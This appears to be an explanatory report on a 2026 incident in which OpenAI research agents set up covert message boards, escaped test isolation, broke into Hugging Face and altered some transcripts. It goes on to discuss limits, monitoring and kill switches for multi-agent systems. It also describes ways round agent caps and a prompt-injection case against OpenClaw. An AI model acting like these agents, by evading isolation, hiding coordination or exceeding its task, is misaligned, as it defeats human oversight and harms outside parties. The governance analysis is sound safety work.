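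Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for anyone to read in the time available, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one researcher jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

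The basic counts are still fairly reliable. The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages from the board to the exact action that produced them, and they estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity there. The agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The figures for agents' motives are less reliable because they come from an AI classification that nobody had time to check in detail.

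Two gaps matter more for explaining the incident. The large set of transcripts contained only agents that had used the board, so it can't show how they differed from the many thousands that didn't. The investigators also had no access to the research model and did not study how its training had shaped its behaviour. The only evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how the incident was explained.

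### What caused it

Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for other approaches. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Agents with easier tasks may have finished and left, which would explain part of the difference, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

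The research model's training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the longer agents could reason, the more likely they were to use the board. About 95% of the attackers ran this model, but neither report gives the number of agents that ran each model in the test, so the figure doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to join than GPT-5.6 Sol.

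OpenAI normally gives its models an official tool for talking to other agents. During training, some agents learned to improvise channels when they lacked it, and the training process rewarded them for doing so. In one training run, unauthorised messages stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, mentions the view that a model tuned for cooperation made such messaging "somewhat expected". Erasing the old board on 6 July achieved little, partly because OpenAI had trained the research model while earlier boards were in use.

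Davenport and others see the incident as a warning about large groups. In support of this view, the investigators believe that the agents together reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Being in a group also weakened the agents' scruples. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task, but noted that its peers were doing it and carried on. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

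The opposing view is that badly trained agents and poor isolation caused the incident, and that the group only made it worse. On 8 May, days before the first message board, an agent working alone on an impossible task had tried to break out of its isolation. After the incident, OpenAI also tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get. In these preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100. A drop that large, without a change in the number of agents, is the best evidence that individual behaviour was a major cause.

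But the number of agents can matter even when each one rarely misbehaves. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a group of ten has about a 0.1% chance of containing such an agent, and a group of 20,000 has an 86% chance. Making each agent 100 times less likely to start a board would reduce the larger group's chance to about 2%. The July agents started boards more than once, and the founder of the main board didn't know that others had set one up about five hours earlier.

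The number of agents was dangerous mainly because they all used the same store. If OpenAI had given each group of ten agents its own store, and the groups had no other way to reach each other, a founder could have recruited at most nine others, even with 20,000 agents running at once. The incident is therefore better evidence for limiting how many agents share a service than for limiting how many agents a company may run.

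Better isolation might not have held, because the agents searched for weaknesses for days. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Nobody has reported repeating the test in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time, which would be necessary to find out how much each cause contributed. Researchers could, for example, remove the impossible tasks or give each agent a separate store.

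### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August, it paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as TechSpot reported.

OpenAI's plan of action relied heavily on monitoring what agents write while they reason. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That would take about an hour, whereas the July board took three hours to attract 53 agents. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made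 the claim after it knew what to look for. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as running the monitored models.

OpenAI also planned to change its training to discourage cheating and teach agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. Unlike isolation, this training should still help if agents find one another again.

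Despite the first measures, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, may continue.

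In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment that the company had tested by having its strongest models attack it. The findings included communication between isolated tasks. Keeping agents apart was evidently still difficult three months after the incident, although OpenAI was now actively looking for such failures.

OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, after which research models must stop producing output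 within 35 seconds.

A halt that fast would have made a great difference on 11 July, but nobody knew to order one. The main board had been running for more than two days by then, and OpenAI took another eight days to notice that something was wrong.

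## Putting a limit into practice, within one organisation and between several

A written limit on a group of agents is only as effective as the software that enforces it. A company that wants to run a specified set of agents needs a list of everything in the system, a rule for adding agents, a regular check that the running system matches the list, and a way to stop the system. It can do all of this for agents it owns, but once they interact with other companies' agents, nobody has the full list, and control depends on agreements between owners and on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

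### What goes on the list

The furniture company's entry for its coder might look like this. Without the measures in the last column, each entry would only be a request to the agent.

| Entry | For the coder | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One exact version | Software refuses to start any other |
| Instructions | A dated file | Only a manager can edit the file |
| Permissions | Read a copy of the delivery records, write scripts | The coder has no other tools |
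| Links | Planner, retriever, checker | The executor can't open the coder's folder |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens a week | Software ends the run when they are spent |
| End time | Monday at noon | A timer that the coder can't change |
| New agents | Two helpers, which can't create others | The helpers lack the tool for creating agents |

Even the entry for the model can be unreliable. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for helpers in its coding tool Claude Code, describes a built-in helper called Explore. When the main agent runs the model Fable, Explore usually runs on whichever version of Opus the short name "opus" currently refers to. A list that just says "Opus" could therefore refer to different models from month to month. Users can also set fallback models, which a helper uses when its own model is unavailable. Claude Code adds a warning to the helper's report when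 this happens, but the company using the tool may never have tested the replacement.

Instructions can also change during a run. Claude Code picks up an edited helper definition within seconds and uses it the next time it delegates a task. An agent with permission to edit these definitions could therefore give a future helper more tools. Administrators can install definitions that override users' definitions with the same name, but this alone doesn't block a helper with a new name.

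If agents can create other agents, an agent that is not allowed to send email could create a helper that is, so permissions need a rule of their own. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each new agent narrower permissions than its creator has, and checking the new agent's authority again at every sensitive action.

A company would also limit the number of decisions each reviewer handles to what one person can check properly, and pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds that limit. To find the number, it could slip known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. This limit would be based on measurement, unlike Davenport's guess of ten, and could differ between a team that approves refunds and one that proofreads drafts.

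### How quickly spawning adds up

Suppose each agent may create b others, each of those may create b more, and so on down to depth d, where the original agent is at depth zero. The total is

S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying by b and subtracting S cancels all the terms in between and leaves bS − S = b^(d+1) − 1. So if b is more than 1,

S = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
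|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 | 364 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 | 3,906 |

If each agent can create five others, to a depth of four, 625 of the 781 possible agents are at the lowest level. Reducing the depth to three cuts the total to 156, while reducing the number each agent can create to four cuts it only to 341. A company with a cap of ten agents could let each agent create two others to a depth of two, but not three others, since that could produce 13 agents.

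The formula gives the total only if b counts every child an agent ever creates. Many products count only active children, so an agent can create another when one finishes. The formula then limits how many agents run at once, and the total has no limit. If 20 agents may run at once and each takes six minutes, a system can run 200 an hour. Finished agents still matter because they can leave files for later ones, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

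A shared allowance for new agents is easier to control than a separate one for each agent. Suppose the planner may add nine agents, and any helper that creates its own must take them from the same nine. The group can then never have more than ten members, however many levels of helpers it has and however long it runs.

A shared budget works in a similar way. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes one that covers all the helpers in a run of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In Vaughan's example, the helpers have 100,000 tokens between them, and Codex ends the turn when they run out. If each helper needs at least 5,000 tokens to read its task and report back, no more than 20 can finish. The budget also limits how long the agents can work, which a cap on their number doesn't do.

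### Limits in current products

Default limits vary widely between products. Anthropic documented the figures below for Claude Code in November 2026, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gave the figures for OpenClaw in October. In May, OpenAI listed Codex's default as six agents at once. By September, an example in OpenAI's documentation used eight, so the default may have changed.

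| Product | Agents at once | Depth | Total created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code helpers | 20 per session | 3 | No limit |
| Codex | 6 | 1 | Limited only by an optional token budget |
| OpenAI's Multi-agent | 3 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| OpenClaw | 5 active children per agent | 5 | No limit in these settings |

OpenClaw's default limit of eight running helpers applies separately to each agent that creates them, so it doesn't reduce the 3,906 agents that the formula allows at once. A user who wants a small group has to lower the depth or the number of children.

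Claude Code's limit of 20 has several exceptions. Resuming a finished helper skips the check, so resumed helpers can push the number above 20. The limit doesn't apply in sessions with the ultracode setting, and agents in teams and workflows have separate limits. A company could therefore write "at most 20 agents" on its list and exceed that number without changing the default limit.

A workflow is a script, written by Claude, that controls which agents run and in what order. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* says one run can involve dozens to hundreds of agents. The guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives the limits in July 2026 as 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, to guard against runaway loops.

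Users can read the script before it runs, so a workflow is the closest of these features to a specified assembly. But a script doesn't always fix the number of agents. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent lists the files in a folder and the script starts one agent for each file. If the folder has 300 files, a user who approves the script approves 301 agents, perhaps without realising it.

Approval also depends on the settings. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, users approve only the first workflow they launch, or none if ultracode is on. When another program runs Claude Code, the approval prompt never appears, although other permission rules still apply.

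Documentation can also be out of date. claudefa.st's guide *Nested subagents* (June 2026) noted that Anthropic's documentation still had the rule that helpers couldn't create helpers after an update had allowed it. A company that copied this rule onto its list would have had a wrong list without anyone there making a mistake.

### Checking and stopping a system

To check the list, a company needs a record that the agents can't edit. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every running agent, even identical copies, and a log of all actions and messages. The company can then search the log for identities that aren't on the list. It can also find unlisted links by looking for files that one agent wrote and another read.

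The company should also try to break its own rules, for example by telling a helper at the lowest permitted level to create another. Claude Code would probably pass this test, because it withholds the tool for creating agents from nearly all helpers at that level and returns an error to the rest. But a helper that can run commands might be able to start a new session of Claude Code with its own allowance of 20, so the list of permitted commands matters as much as the depth limit.

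Logs don't always show which agent caused a failure. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a 2025 study in which the best AI system identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were still unsure about 15–30% of cases. Newer models may do better, but a company shouldn't assume it can find the cause after a failure.

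Stopping an agent has to stop its helpers too. OpenClaw passes a stop order down the whole tree of agents. When a user resets a conversation and some helpers can't be stopped, it reports a failure so that the user can look for them. If an agent in the middle of the tree has crashed, the order may not reach the helpers below it, and they may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend a time limit for each agent, which works even if no message reaches it, and caps on the number of agents and their computing use to limit the damage until the time runs out.

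### What counts as one agent

A company can choose its own way of counting agents, but a legal cap needs one that everyone must use. Suppose on Monday the furniture company's five agents all run the same model, and the coder starts two helpers. One helper crashes, and the coder starts a replacement. The checker sends the model 30 questions at once, one for each test case.

| Way of counting | Number | Within a cap of ten? |
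|---|---|---|
| Different models | 1 | Yes |
| Agents running at once | 7 | Yes |
| Agents started during the day | 8 | Yes |
| Agents running at once, including parallel calls to the model | 37 | No |

By Reid and colleagues' definition, seven agents are running at once. The 30 calls don't count because each just returns an answer and doesn't run a loop of planning, acting and observing. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to limit how much people have to supervise, since a call that can't act needs little supervision.

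However, ordinary code can easily turn a series of calls to a model into an agent by carrying out the action in each answer and sending the result back to the model. A law that exempted single calls would therefore have to define them by what the software does with the answers.

It is also unclear how a cap should count restarted sessions. An agent that restarts with its saved memory is for most purposes the same agent, but one that restarts with an empty memory is closer to a new one. If a cap covered only agents running at once, a company could run 1,000 agents ten at a time and have each group leave its work for the next. A cap on all the agents a company ever started would prevent this, but a system that crashed often would use up its allowance without getting any larger.

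A company could try to get around a limit on linked agents by calling 50 of them five separate systems of ten. To prevent this, lawmakers could borrow from the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI. Nugteren explains that the Commission would assess several components as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision.

But this approach depends on the agents having a common purpose, and the agents that OpenAI meant to isolate in July officially had none. A cap could instead count all agents that can affect each other as one system. Taken literally, this would put every agent that can read and post on the public web into one enormous system. Limiting the rule to channels that the company runs would avoid this, but two groups could then communicate through a public website and still count as separate. Lawmakers would have to choose between a rule that groups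 too many agents together and one that groups too few.

### When nobody holds the full list

Suppose ten companies each run ten agents that trade with one another. Every company complies with a cap of ten agents per company, but together they have 100 agents and 4,950 possible pairs. Of these, 450 pairs (10 × 45) are within a single company. The other 4,500, or 91%, are between agents with different owners, so no company can inspect both agents.

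In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who could list them all | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation | Fixed message formats, narrow permissions, tests of the whole system |
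| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | A shared platform, if all the owners report to it | Joint tests, shared identities, signed records, automatic pauses |
| Open | No common authority | Nobody | Few permissions and narrow goals, or voluntary identity and reputation systems |

A company can change tiers without noticing. If the furniture company adds an agent that reads customers' replies to its apology emails, some of those replies may come from the customers' own agents. The company would then be linked to agents it doesn't govern and can't list. An agent can also create such a link itself. The security company Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions could make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat channel and accept messages from an attacker.

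Mistakes are harder to undo when they involve agents with different owners. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller now has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have avoided this by making the agent check its limit again before committing, and the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period.

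Under federated governance, owners can agree on a common identity system and sign records of what their own agents do. A signature shows that an owner stands by its record, but not that the record is true. A shared platform can also monitor for patterns that no single owner would see, such as prices rising together, and can slow or pause trading. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds for a pause secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

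In an open environment, a company can either give its agent few permissions and a narrow job, or let it do more and rely on voluntary standards to identify trustworthy partners. The narrow option is available now. The broader one needs infrastructure that doesn't exist, and most of the unsolved problems in the report concern that infrastructure:

- No widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure connections to websites nearly universal.
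- Anyone can give one agent many identities and have them praise each other, and no reputation system in use fully prevents this.
- If a failure spreads between platforms, nobody has the authority to halt it everywhere.
- Nobody can monitor the whole population for small groups of agents that are gaining too much power.

Problems remain even when one organisation owns everything. Risk assessors normally want a list of everything a new system might do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent, so many such agents never get beyond trials. One option is to approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, much as Claude Code's users can approve a workflow. Companies also rarely publish their failures, so others can't learn from them. Reid and colleagues describe controls and who could apply each one, but they don't rank the controls by effectiveness or recommend any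 laws.

### What governments and institutions ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Nugteren, it treats collusion and miscoordination as tendencies that developers must test for. Its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, and it lists interaction with other AI systems as a relevant ability.

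Testing one model's tendencies can miss what happens when models interact. Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, but in under 3% when used separately. The study examined people deliberately misusing combinations of safe models, so it doesn't show how often agents would cause such harm by accident.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider sees only its own side of the interaction. If an incident involves both a model and the system built on it, the model's developer reports to the EU's AI Office and the system's provider reports to a national authority, so both reports might leave out the interaction. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wants developers to state where they haven't tested interactions,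 and wants agents to carry identifiers that other systems can verify. She thinks the companies that build and use agent systems should be mainly responsible for testing those systems in the setting where they are used.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026), which is guidance rather than law, warns that risks can arise at the level of the whole system and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Reid and colleagues also cite it on managing agents' identities within a company's existing access system and on mapping which data crosses between organisations. Nugteren cites another guidance document, the University of California, Berkeley's *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), for the point that agents create accountability problems that risk management within a single organisation can't solve. She mentions no limit on the number of agents in the EU code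 or in either of these documents.

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced a set of proposals for agents with different owners, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It covers five areas:

- **Identify:** standard IDs for agents and registers of models
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents interact, including whether they collude
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment fast enough for AI systems
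- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they spread
- **Incentivise:** liability, insurance and purchasing rules that reward good behaviour

IDs and registers would let investigators work out afterwards which agents took part in an incident, even if nobody had a full list beforehand. None of the five areas limits how many agents may interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, the workshop brought together 40 experts, and a follow-up seminar was to discuss who should carry out each action. That is a large gap, because an ID system can't operate until someone issues the IDs. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* also calls for registers, IDs and central incident reporting, and suggests maritime law as a model because it sets obligations for cooperation between countries.

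### Closed groups or governed populations

Advocates of specified assemblies want to prevent most open-ended groups from forming. Others accept that agents belonging to different owners will deal with one another, and want to govern the results. Baronchelli (2026), one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiment, argues for this second approach in *Who governs the swarm?* and expects agents to negotiate prices, make bookings and shortlist applications, mostly without a person watching.

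Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a layer of digital markets a "sandbox economy" in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They warn that it is likely to emerge by accident and spill over into the human economy. Reid and colleagues also warn that capable agents could earn more money, use it to buy more computing power and become more capable still. Tomašev and colleagues propose "mission economies", in which markets direct agents towards a shared goal, but nobody has tried these at scale.

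Baronchelli points out that people authorise their own agents' deals, but nobody authorises the standard prices and terms that emerge from thousands of deals. He thinks the result is more likely to be a few platforms that each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, than the single ruler the philosopher Thomas Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder. He would rather divide power among several institutions, as financial markets do. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined result of many agents' actions can reach anybody with the authority to put it right.

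His best argument against relying on composition limits is that groups can comply with every such limit and still cause harm together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that each reacted to the other's price, and the price of a biology book reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Each seller could have listed its own program in full, and two programs are well within any proposed cap. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but that would be a limit on actions rather than composition.

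Limits on how capable agents may be can also put the people who follow them at a disadvantage. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell items for 69 of its employees. People with a stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the seller had the stronger model and $38 when the seller had the weaker one. People with the weaker model didn't notice the disadvantage. A company that did notice would have a reason to abandon its limits unless its competitors had to follow them too.

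Supporters of composition limits can reply that institutions for open populations may arrive too late and act too slowly. An ID helps identify who was responsible for harm but doesn't prevent it, and an agent without an ID can still cause harm. OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, yet the attack was traced to them only nine days after it began. A regulator dealing with thousands of owners would usually know less. A company can restrict its own agents today without waiting for anyone else.

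The two approaches can be combined. If each of the ten trading companies let only one of its agents deal with outsiders, the possible pairs with different owners would fall from 4,500 to 45, and a marketplace would have to identify and monitor ten agents instead of 100. Each of these agents would be an obvious target for attackers, so it should have few permissions inside its own company. They might also coordinate their prices, as Anthropic's sellers did, so somebody would still have to monitor the whole market.
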